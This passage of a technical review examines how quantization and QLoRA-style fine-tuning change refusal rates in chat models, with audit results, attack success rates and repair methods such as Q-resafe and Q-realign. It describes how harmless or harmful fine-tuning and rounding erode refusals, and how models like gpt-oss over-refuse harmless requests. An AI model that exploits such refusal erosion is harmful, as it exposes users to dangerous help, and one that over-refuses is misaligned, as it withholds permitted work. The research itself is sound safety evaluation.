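In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on ordinary web text and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same passages. Which texts quantization degrades therefore seems to depend mainly on the original model. This is compatible with Kaya's results, because a model can be sensitive on the same prompts under every method while the method determines whether it shifts towards refusing or complying.

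Kaya did not test bitsandbytes or its NF4 format, which QLoRA uses. NF4's levels are unevenly spaced, so its quantization error differs from that of the MLX format. The results vary too much between 4-bit formats to predict from them whether an NF4 version of these models would refuse more or less often.

The two 16-bit merges differ by E, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice between them could matter. In Kaya's chat models, adding E in 16-bit storage moved compliance by 5 to 11 points in the two cases with a shift, but by less in most combinations of model and setting. The two merges could differ by similar amounts if the adapter neither cancels E nor changes how the model responds to it.

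### Why close decisions flip first

A model's margin on a prompt is the gap between its score for one choice and its score for the other, such as refusing and complying. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) uses a simple model of how quantization affects such decisions. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the decision flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

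where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of one σ, 16% of the decisions flip. At two σ it is 2.3%, and at four σ almost none.

The paper tested this on reward models, which score replies for use in training, with NF4 among the quantizers. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred at margins below two σ. A 3B reward model in NF4 changed 2.7% of its decisions, but its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. These results show label churn in QLoRA's own format, though they measure choices between two replies rather than refusal. The formula worked less well for chat models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B with simple 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

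Symmetric noise better explains why individual prompts switch between refusal and compliance than why the overall refusal rate changes. It can change the rate if many more prompts lie just on one side of the refusal boundary than on the other, but then any noise of that size would move the rate in the same direction. Kaya's random errors moved each model's rate in both directions, and the average change was close to zero.

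A systematic change in the margins can explain the shifts. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied sixteen language models in 2026 and, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes their result, found that the margin after quantization is roughly

m′ ≈ c·m + b

with c usually below 1. Shrinking a margin towards zero cannot by itself flip a decision, since c·m has the same sign as m. The offset b can. With m as the margin in favour of refusing, c = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a refusal with a margin of 0.6 ends up at −0.02 and turns into compliance. One with a margin of 3 ends up at 1.9 and survives. A positive b would turn some compliant replies into refusals, as in Kaya's Llama model. Smaller margins also leave decisions more exposed to noise.

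The values of c and b vary between models. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted a line of the same form to a small model that makes classification decisions. At 4 bits, it found almost no shrinkage (c = 1.01), but an offset of −0.43 and a lot of noise.

*QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in quantized models, argues that refusals of openly harmful requests survive quantization because safety training reinforces them directly and gives them wide margins, while behaviour with narrow margins changes first. This fits Kaya's results, since both shifts appeared where the original model was often close to complying. But Kadadekar measured refusals partly on openly harmful requests and found losses of more than 50 points. Either those small models had narrow margins even on openly harmful requests, or the losses had some cause besides ordinary rounding noise.

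### Why audits disagree

Other audits have been more reassuring than Kadadekar's. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine chat models from six families in 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded no more often than at 16 bits on seven of the nine. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

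*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared quantizers on two models with 1,067 difficult questions. The table gives the share of replies that a language-model judge considered safe. Unlike a refusal rate, this share includes harmless answers as well as refusals.

| Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
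| 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unquantized, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five human raters confirmed the result for Llama, judging 90.6% of the original model's replies safe and 90.8% of the QUIK version's. According to Kaya, a later version of the audit covers 66 quantized models, and still no method is consistently safest.

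The matched perturbations best explain this variety. Each combination of model and quantizer has its own rounding error, which can increase or decrease refusal. Audits that use different models, group sizes or calibration texts therefore test different errors, and there is no reason to expect them to agree on an average effect of "4-bit quantization". For the same reason, a ranking of quantizers on one model is of little use for another model.

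Differences in prompt setup add to the disagreement. Llama's drop of 10.3 points appeared when the model generated its whole reply. When the same prompts came with the opening of the reply already supplied, the drop was only 1.3 points and not distinguishable from zero. Auditors who tested only one of these settings would have reported either a large effect or none, depending on which they used.

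The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. For one Mistral build, Kadadekar's phrase matching and language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. A consistent bias would matter less, because it would affect the original and the quantized model equally. But quantization can also change how a model words its refusals, so the bias may differ between the two.

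Many audits are also too small. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest shift that a paired test can reliably detect. With m prompts (m is a count here, not a margin) and a share ρ of them changing label between the 16-bit and NF4 versions, it is at most

δ = (z₁ + z₂) √(ρ/m)

For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₁ + z₂ is 2.8. With the 18% churn that Kaya saw at 4 bits, 100 prompts can reliably reveal only shifts of at least about 12 points. Detecting a 5-point shift takes 562 prompts, and a 2-point shift takes about 3,500. Small audits will therefore miss most real effects, and will tend to overestimate the effects they detect. In Kaya's data, for example, 4-bit Qwen3-4B was 10 points more compliant than the original on a first set of 200 adversarial prompts. On 400 new prompts, the difference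 was 3.8 points and not significant after correction.

Sampling makes single results even less stable. In Prasad and Pal's experiment, raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, destabilized decisions more than quantization did, and the two effects did not reinforce each other. In vulnerable models, the study's measure of changed decisions reached 53% at the highest temperature, even when the average attack success rate changed little.

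Nearly all the models in these audits have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it quantizes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, rather than the weights. In that study, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%. The number of bits at which refusals began to collapse differed widely between model families.

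### The refusal direction is a weak predictor

It would be convenient to detect a change in refusal from inside the model, without generating and judging thousands of replies. One candidate is the refusal direction. At some point in the network, researchers average the internal values that a model computes for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

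Earlier work found that this single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the refusal direction r in a Llama-2 and a Llama-3 chat model before and after compression. After 8-bit quantization or AWQ, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. After pruning, which sets many weights to zero, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. They conclude that quantized models stay as safe as the original because they keep its refusal mechanism. However, their table of attack success rates covers only the original and pruned models. They gave the quantized models harmful prompts to test whether r controls refusal, but that test was not designed to measure whether quantization had weakened refusal.

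Kadadekar's data contradict the inference. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, even those whose refusal rate fell by more than 50 points, and it didn't distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.

The cosine can miss such losses because it compares only the orientation of r in the two models. Whether a model refuses a prompt depends on how far its internal state lies along that direction and on how later layers process that state. Rounding can move the state on every prompt without rotating r.

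Kaya measured each build's position along the refusal direction. On replies that had already been started, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B was 0.80 units closer to compliance than the original, and the mirrored error moved the model slightly the other way. Llama's 4-bit version moved a little towards refusal. Both models' 4-bit shifts match their behaviour. But MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian errors moved Qwen by 0.61 and 0.66 units without making it more compliant, and on adversarial prompts its 4-bit version moved by 1.42 units with no significant change in behaviour. Across all builds, the rank correlation between position and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant). The Llama version with twice the real error refused the most, even though it had moved towards compliance along the refusal direction.

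Examining a single direction may also miss part of how a model refuses. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* describes a range of models, from those that concentrate refusal in one direction to those that spread it over many, and attributes the difference to post-training. A model can also recognize danger and still comply, so a harmful reply doesn't show whether the model recognized the danger. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) therefore proposes measuring recognition separately, before the model writes its first token.

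Kadadekar tried other internal measures with little more success. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest, but this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals. Kadadekar had better results with a score for how much the wording of refusals had changed, based on their length and the variety of their opening phrases. It flagged all nine dangerous builds and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. Kadadekar set the score's weights and threshold on these same builds, so it may do worse on new ones. It also requires replies to harmful requests, and a developer who has those can count the refusals directly.

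## Refusal in models that were fine-tuned and then quantized, and its repair

Fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even when the data contain nothing harmful. Quantizing the model afterwards changes refusal again, making it weaker or stronger. Quantization can also change a fine-tuned model more than it would have changed the original. Few experiments separate these effects, but researchers have proposed several repairs, some of which restore refusal with few resources.

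### A design that separates the effects

Four models are enough to separate the effects: the original and the fine-tuned model, each in 16 bits and in 4 bits. With R for the refusal rate,

fine-tuning effect = R(tuned, 16) − R(original, 16)

quantization effect = R(original, 4) − R(original, 16)

interaction = [R(tuned, 4) − R(tuned, 16)] − [R(original, 4) − R(original, 16)]

Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests in 16 bits and 93% in 4 bits, while the fine-tuned model refuses 85% in 16 bits and 73% in 4 bits. Of the 22-point fall from 95% to 73%, fine-tuning alone accounts for 10 points, quantization alone for 2, and their interaction for the other 10. A developer who tested only the original 16-bit model and the fine-tuned 4-bit model could not separate these effects.

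Fine-tuning and quantization should interact to some extent. Under the noise formula from the previous section, if fine-tuning halves a refusal's margin from 2σ to 1σ, the chance that rounding flips it rises from 2.3% to 16%.

QLoRA needs further comparisons because the base is already in 4 bits during training:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| LoRA on a 16-bit base and QLoRA, same data, each as trained | The effect of training and running on a 4-bit base |
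| One QLoRA model before and after a 16-bit merge | The effect of merging |
| The merged model before and after requantization | The effect of the second rounding |

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, were among the first to study both fine-tuning and quantization, but they never applied both to the same model. They attacked each model with an automated search for prompts that get past its refusals, using 50 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded on 64% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on 100% for two models fine-tuned from it. In a separate test, quantizing the original changed the rate to 38% at 8 bits, 42% at 4 bits and 86% at 2 bits. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, the rate rose at 4 and 8 bits, from 48% to 50% (a difference of one request) and 60%. Some of the fine-tuned models came from a base model that was never a chat model, so their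 scores don't show what fine-tuning does to existing refusals.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 16 bits, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider spread than any change from quantization. The two models that refused least were medical models without instruction tuning. Two of the five lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose medical knowledge had declined least. Because the five models have different origins, the effect of medical training on their scores can't be separated from the effects of their other differences.

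### Ordinary fine-tuning on a 4-bit base

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a setup close to QLoRA. They loaded Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B in 4 bits and trained LoRA adapters on two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with all safety questions removed. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of these requests that the model fulfilled.

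To find out whether the data or the training procedure was responsible, the researchers had Llama answer the training questions and then trained it on its own answers. The training still used quantization and LoRA, but the model had little new to learn. Its safety declined only slightly over five epochs, far less than with the human-written answers. This is good evidence that 4-bit adapter training does little damage by itself. It doesn't rule out an interaction between the data and the procedure, because training a model on its own answers probably also changes its weights much less. The experiment didn't include a 16-bit run on the human-written answers, which would have tested for an interaction.

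Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal without 4-bit training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on grade-school mathematics weakened refusal in two chat models, though less than training on harmful data did.

After four epochs on Dolly, with random sampling of replies, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests depending on the seed. A nine-point difference between a LoRA run and a QLoRA run could therefore be chance. Fraser and colleagues also found that a higher rate of fulfilled requests does not always come with more toxic replies. When the models complied with requests for hate speech, fine-tuning made Mistral's replies more toxic but left Llama's about as toxic as before.

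### The gpt-oss case: over-refusal comes back

The clearest measurement of how fine-tuning and quantization interact concerns over-refusal. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in MXFP4, and the 20B version refused many harmless requests, such as a request for five ways to make fire. NVIDIA converted the model to bfloat16, fine-tuned it to answer safe prompts, and then compared two ways of returning it to MXFP4 (*Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4*, 2025). The first was ordinary post-training quantization, and the second was quantization-aware training, a further round of training at a low learning rate in which the software simulates the 4-bit rounding whenever it computes the loss. NVIDIA also trained the model to reason in other languages.

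| gpt-oss-20B | Safe prompts, pass rate | Multilingual reasoning, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned, bfloat16 | 98% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, then quantized | 59% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned, then quantization-aware training | 97% | 100% |

Ordinary quantization removed 39 of the 68 points gained on safe prompts. Converting the original MXFP4 weights to bfloat16 and back should change nothing, as Li and colleagues found with the 120B version. If so, quantization has no effect on the original model, and the whole 39-point loss comes from the interaction between fine-tuning and quantization. This matches the half-step rule's prediction that, for on-grid weights, refusals that training removed will return.

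After the same kind of quantization, 88% of the gain on the multilingual task remained, compared with 43% of the gain on the safe prompts. A developer who tested only the multilingual task would have missed most of the loss on the safe prompts. Reductions in over-refusal may be more fragile than gains in reasoning in another language, but the two training runs used different data, and one may have produced larger weight updates.

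Quantization-aware training recovered nearly all of what was lost, but it also trained the model for longer. The comparison did not include a model given the same extra training in 16 bits before ordinary quantization, so some of the recovery could come from larger updates. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* reports lower accuracy when developers skip the 16-bit training stage and start with simulated rounding.

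NVIDIA did not report how the fine-tuned models responded to harmful requests. A model that learned to answer 98% of safe prompts might also have become more likely to answer unsafe ones, and quantization might have reversed that change too.

### What Q-resafe measured

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the most data on refusal in models that were both fine-tuned and quantized. The paper tests Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, quantized to 4 and 8 bits with four methods. AWQ involves no fine-tuning, AQLM fine-tunes as part of the quantization, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains an adapter. The paper classes all four as quantization methods, which obscures the fact that three of them also fine-tune the model on new data.

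The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The last row shows the result of the paper's own repair.

| Method | Llama, 4 bits | Llama, 8 bits | Gemma, 4 bits | Gemma, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 17.1% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% | 20.7% | 18.4% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 37.1% |
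| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 9.8% |

The original 16-bit models answered 0.3% (Llama) and 9.2% (Gemma), so QLoRA looks by far the most harmful. Fine-tuning, rather than rounding, probably caused most of the increase. Rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits than at 4, yet the QLoRA results at the two precisions differ by only 0.6 points for Llama and 2.3 for Gemma.

The content of the training data mattered much more than the number of bits. With harmful data, the rate for the 4-bit Llama model with QLoRA rose to about 85%. Even the rate for AQLM, which was only 18.5% with ordinary conversations, rose to 77.4%. Developers should therefore check any dataset that a quantizer trains on as carefully as they check fine-tuning data.

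The appendix on fine-tuned models comes closest to the four-model design but lacks some of the scores it needs. For ordinary conversations, it doesn't report a score for the fine-tuned 16-bit model, so we can't tell how much of QLoRA's 42% would have occurred without quantization. It does report that score for the harmful data, where fine-tuning brought the 16-bit Llama model to 50.0% in the smallest setting, compared with 85.3% for 4-bit QLoRA and 83.2% for 8-bit QLoRA. Again, the number of bits explains little of the gap, so differences in the training procedure probably matter more. None of these tables give scores for the quantized models before fine-tuning, so the interaction between quantization and fine-tuning can't be calculated.

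Under an attack that varies the sampling settings, the 16-bit Llama model answered 25.1% and the AWQ version 42.4%, so quantization accounts for about 17 points. The paper instead compares the 42.4% with the original model's 0.3%, which was not measured under the same settings. Across the six settings tested, 4-bit AWQ added between 4.5 and 17.3 points for Llama and between 5.7 and 7.5 for Gemma.

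A smaller test of NF4 found an attack success rate of 23.9% before repair and 5.5% after. The paper doesn't name the model. It also reports 19.2% for an 8-bit format, which is hard to reconcile with the shifts of about one point that Kaya found at 8 bits. The evaluation prompt may be part of the reason, since for most tests it included an instruction to always do what users ask.

### How the Q-resafe repair works

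The repair trains the quantized model to answer more like the 16-bit one. It runs as follows:

1. Give each calibration prompt to both models. Label the 16-bit model's reply as preferred and the quantized model's reply as rejected.
2. Score every weight by the size of its value times its gradient, |w·g|, averaged over the calibration data. Mark the highest-scoring share, τ, as safety-critical. The default is 60%, and the software repeats the scoring at intervals.
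3. Train an adapter with the DPO loss, using the quantized model as the reference.
4. Quantize the adapter update to the model's own format and add it to the quantized weights.

With Q⁰ for the quantized weights and M for a mask that is 1 at safety-critical weights and 0 elsewhere, the result is

Q = Q⁰ + Quant(M ⊙ BA)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Quantizing the update separately gives it scales of its own, so a small update need not round to zero as it would in a sum with much larger weights. But storing the patched weights as a single 4-bit matrix would usually require another rounding, with the losses described earlier. The 4-bit Llama files grew from 2.8 GB with QLoRA to 3.5 GB with the repair.

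The algorithm enforces the mask only loosely, because it freezes entries of A and B instead of masking their product. Each entry that still changes can affect a whole row or column of the update. The update is also not always low-rank. The main experiments use a rank of 2,048, at which A and B together have as many entries as the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix they update.

Chen and colleagues also repaired the 4-bit QLoRA model with simpler methods. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data left an attack success rate of 26.9%, while ordinary DPO reached 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe. Selecting which weights to update therefore reduced compute from 3.8 to 1.2 GPU hours but did not improve safety. Updating all the weights gave an attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.8% for the selected 60% and 13.9% for only 20%. For a developer with a QLoRA setup, ordinary DPO on pairs made this way is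 a reasonable first attempt.

The repair preserved general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, the repaired 4-bit Llama model scored 7.14, compared with 6.44 for QLoRA and 6.65 for the 16-bit original. On AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, it scored slightly below the original, at 69.7 against 71.4. Neither test measures whether the repair preserves a skill the developer has just trained. If the preferred replies come from the chat model as it was before fine-tuning, DPO may pull the model back towards its old behaviour on the new task as well.

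For AWQ models, the repair involves no training and keeps the safety-critical weights in 16 bits. This brought the attack success rate to within 1.3 points of the 16-bit model's under every sampling setting. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reimplemented the selection rule and reports better results with its own rule, especially when fewer weights stay in 16 bits. That study's main setting keeps 60% of the weights in 16 bits. With the rest in 4 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, which gives up most of the saving from quantization.

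### Restoring refusal during quantization

Another option is to choose the rounding so that it favours refusal. Ordinary quantization can make refusal more or less likely, without controlling which. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) searches for quantization settings that make it more likely.

They start from the original chat model, before fine-tuning. In each layer, they train a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the layer's internal values h. The classifier's score is v·h + c, and a positive score means harmful. Fine-tuning blurs this separation, and Q-realign tries to restore it. When quantizing the fine-tuned model, it adjusts the scaling and the clipping range of each layer to minimize two losses:

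- for harmless prompts, the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization
- for harmful prompts, λ log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + c))), where ĥ is the quantized layer's internal value and λ sets the weight of this loss

Ignoring λ, a harmful prompt with a score of −2 contributes a loss of 2.13, and one with a score of +3 contributes 0.05. The quantizer therefore moves harmful prompts further into the harmful side of the original model's boundary while leaving harmless ones in place. It needs 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts but no written refusals.

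The main experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned with LoRA on Alpaca mixed with varying amounts of harmful data, and then quantize its weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful data | 3.07% | 0.77% | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| 5% harmful | 40.38% | 7.88% | 48.0 | 47.2 |
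| 10% harmful | 44.23% | 8.65% | 48.3 | 47.8 |

The first row matters most for an ordinary developer, and there was little to repair in that case. A much simpler defence, which leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it back when the model is in use, did almost as well there, with 0.96%. Q-realign's advantage is clearer in the other rows.

The 3.07% is far below the 42% that Q-resafe reported for QLoRA, although both papers fine-tuned the same Llama chat model on harmless data and tested it with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The papers used different training data, number formats, prompts and judges, so no single figure can represent the damage that harmless fine-tuning does.

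With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which is closer to a requantized QLoRA model, Q-realign reduced harmful replies from 44.23% to 13.63% and MMLU from 48.3 to 45.4. With 4 bits for both, harmful replies fell to 2.88%, but MMLU fell to 28.4 and the text became less coherent. Tan and colleagues rightly call that safety score meaningless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) raises the same problem for fine-tuning in general, since judges give unreliable safety labels to incoherent replies. Refusal tests should therefore also check that the model's replies are coherent.

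For a 7B model, Q-realign took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory, compared with 14.5 hours and 28.3 GB for the LoRA training. On a consumer RTX 4090, Q-realign took about 40 minutes. The developer can also apply it long after fine-tuning, without the training data.

### A contrastive loss for the quantizer

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also change what the quantizer optimizes, but they use no harmful prompts. Their method compares the quantized model's next-token probabilities, p_Q, with those of the chat model, p_FT, and of the pre-trained model from which it was made, p_PT. The loss is

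KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and α is 0.75. The loss rewards the quantized model for staying close to the chat model and for moving away from the pre-trained one. The software computes the first term over the 500 tokens that the chat model finds most probable, and the second over the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. It then adjusts transformations that reshape the weights before rounding, using 128 passages of Wikipedia text.

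The table gives SafetyBench scores for models with weights and internal values quantized to 4 bits. The middle column shows results for OSTQuant, the quantizer the method builds on.

| Model | 16-bit chat model | OSTQuant | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The method adds little time to quantization, which took 26 minutes instead of 22 for Llama-2-7B on one A100. The benefit is less certain. The gain on Qwen2 is so small that it could be chance, and on Llama-3.1 the score moved up and down between 58.1 and 60.1 as α changed. Wee and colleagues report the best setting. Average scores on eleven ability tests also fell by about a point on Llama-2.

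SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether a model recognizes what is safe, not whether it refuses. The paper plots attack success on AdvBench only for Qwen2, where the contrastive loss did best.

The paper's appendix states that with α = 1, the loss over the full vocabulary is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. This is wrong, because the loss has no lower limit. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the one that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.9 under the chat model and 0.1 under the pre-trained model. With α = 0.75, the loss is −1.32 if the quantized model also gives that token 0.9, but −2.72 if it gives it 0.99. Wherever the two reference models disagree, the quantized model can lower the loss by overshooting the chat model. This may be why perplexity exceeded 69,000 in the full-vocabulary version at α = 1. The overshoot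 should normally be limited, though, because the transformations leave the unrounded model unchanged and can only alter its rounding errors.

A QLoRA developer could use the same loss with the merged model as p_FT and the model before adapter training as p_PT. The loss would then protect the changes made by the adapter. But Wikipedia passages rarely call for a refusal, so prompts from the safety data would probably make better calibration text. Nobody seems to have tried this.

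### Did the repairs cause over-refusal?

None of the three repair studies measured over-refusal. *Q-resafe* reports attack success and general helpfulness, *Q-realign* reports harmful replies and task accuracy, and the paper on the contrastive method reports SafetyBench, ability tests and attack success. General helpfulness tests contain few requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so a model can do well on them and still refuse such requests.

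All three methods risk causing over-refusal. Q-realign moves prompts away from the harmless side if they resemble harmful ones, and its classifiers were trained with ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples. It could therefore treat a question about how to kill a computer process as harmful. The contrastive loss rewards overshooting, and DPO can also overshoot because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In Kaya's tests of ordinary 4-bit chat models, one model complied with fewer harmful requests but also over-refused more. Repaired models need to be tested for over-refusal too, on harmless prompts worded like harmful ones.

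### Refusal before and after a merge

Merging the adapter is the step most specific to QLoRA, but a literature search found no study that reports a QLoRA model's refusal rate both before and after the merge.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closest in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained models to refuse harmful requests using adapters on an NF4 base, then merged the adapters into the original bfloat16 weights before testing, which gives W + D. They asked whether training a model to refuse in words also stops it from calling a web tool to carry out a harmful request. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls became less frequent while the model still used the tool for harmless requests. Some effect of refusal training can therefore survive replacing Ŵ with W. How much was lost is unknown, because the study has no scores for the unmerged models and each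 result comes from one training run.

The study also shows that written refusals alone are an incomplete measure for models that use tools. Before any refusal training, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. Tests that compare an agent before and after merging should therefore count its tool calls as well as its refusals.

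## Training methods whose updates survive the merge

A merge leaves a model's behaviour unchanged if it writes only values that the model was already using in training. Ordinary QLoRA doesn't meet this condition when the developer requantizes the merged weights, because the training loss never included that second rounding. Some methods avoid the problem by restricting the update to changes that the format can store, and others by rounding the sum of the base weights and the update at every training step. A refusal rate measured at the end of such training should also hold for the stored file, as long as the serving software does the same arithmetic.

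The methods differ mainly in whether they change the stored codes, block scales, or per-block offsets that integer formats often add.

### QA-LoRA: one shift for a whole group

QA-LoRA uses an integer format that represents each weight as hq + z, where q is a whole-number code from 0 to 15 at 4 bits, h is the rounding step, and z is the offset, equal to the smallest weight in the group.

Xu and colleagues worked out when an update can join such weights without any rounding. Within a group, the updates have to differ from one another by whole multiples of h, because otherwise the new values no longer lie on evenly spaced levels. Gradient training makes continuous changes and can't keep to this spacing. QA-LoRA therefore gives every weight in a group the same update d, and the merge changes only the offset:

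hq + z + d = hq + (z + d)

Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.07 to 0.10. The rounding step h is 0.17/15 = 0.0113, and W = 0.0300 gets code 9, which stands for 0.0320. An update of +0.0004 raises the offset from −0.0700 to −0.0696 and the weight to 0.0324. Ordinary rounding would have erased this update, which is much smaller than half a step (0.0057). The file must store the offset precisely, because a format that allowed only whole multiples of h as offsets would also erase the update.

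To produce one update per group, the software adds up the inputs in each group before they reach the adapter. With 4,096 inputs in groups of 32, the matrix A receives 128 numbers instead of 4,096, and at rank 64 it shrinks from 262,144 entries to 8,192. The groups can't be too large, because a single group for all the inputs to an output would give the update rank one, and Xu and colleagues report that this significantly lowers accuracy. Small groups need more storage. If each scale and each offset takes 16 bits, groups of 32 add one bit per weight.

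The table compares QA-LoRA with the usual sequence of QLoRA, merging and GPTQ. It shows MMLU scores after training on FLAN v2.

| Model and method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, QLoRA then GPTQ | 41.4 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, QA-LoRA | 47.0 | 44.7 | 33.2 |
| LLaMA-13B, QLoRA then GPTQ | 51.7 | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-13B, QA-LoRA | 52.4 | 51.5 | 44.1 |

The exact merge can't account for all of QA-LoRA's advantage. At 4 bits, the 7B model scored 5.6 points higher with QA-LoRA than with QLoRA and GPTQ, but GPTQ had lowered the QLoRA model's score by only 2.9 points. The other 2.7 points must come from some difference in training or in the base model. The advantage also disappeared in the 4-bit 65B model trained on a different dataset, Alpaca, which scored 62.5 with QA-LoRA and 63.0 with QLoRA and GPTQ.

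QA-LoRA needs a format with offsets, and NVFP4 and MXFP4 have none. Their levels are symmetric around zero, so changing a block's scale can stretch or shrink the weights but can't shift them all in one direction. NF4 also stores only a scale per block. Developers using QA-LoRA therefore have to start from an integer base instead of QLoRA's usual NF4 base.

### Training through the rounding

The most general solution is to put the quantizer inside the training loop. At every step, the software computes the loss with the weights

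W′ = Q(W + sBA)

where Q is the quantizer that will later write the file. This works in any format that the training software can imitate.

The difficulty is the gradient. A tiny change in A or B usually leaves W′ exactly where it was, so the true gradient of the rounding is zero almost everywhere and training would never start. The standard solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but treats Q as if it returned its input unchanged in the backward pass. With V = W + sBA, the code computes

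V + stop(Q(V) − V)

where stop() blocks gradients. The value of this expression is Q(V), but its gradient is that of V.

The adapter stays in high precision, so small changes add up until a stored weight moves to the next value its format can represent. The next loss calculation uses the new value, so if the change makes a desired refusal less likely, later gradients can reverse it or compensate elsewhere. This correction is impossible when rounding happens only after training.

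*L4Q* (2024) is an early method of this kind. As Sandha and colleagues describe it, L4Q adds the adapter to the full-precision weights, quantizes the sum, and trains the quantizer's scale and offset together with the adapter. Training therefore requires the full-precision weights, which loses much of QLoRA's memory saving.

In the *Scale-QLoRA* study, Li and colleagues built their own version, with the rounding in the training loop, for models released in NVFP4 and MXFP4. Requantizing ordinary adapters had lowered accuracy by up to 39 points on these models. With the new method, merging changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points across all combinations of model and task. Training was slower, however. A step on the 8B Llama model took 1,401 milliseconds, compared with 308 for ordinary adapter training, because the software had to requantize every adapted weight at each step. On a 30B mixture-of-experts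 model, the time per step rose from 4,054 to 8,882 milliseconds.

The adapter may also be harder to train with rounding in the loop. When Li and colleagues trained the 30B model on mathematical proofs, its loss on unseen proofs was 0.62 with rounding and 0.44 without. But each figure comes from one run, and the difference on the 8B model was only about 0.01.

### When a different quantizer writes the file

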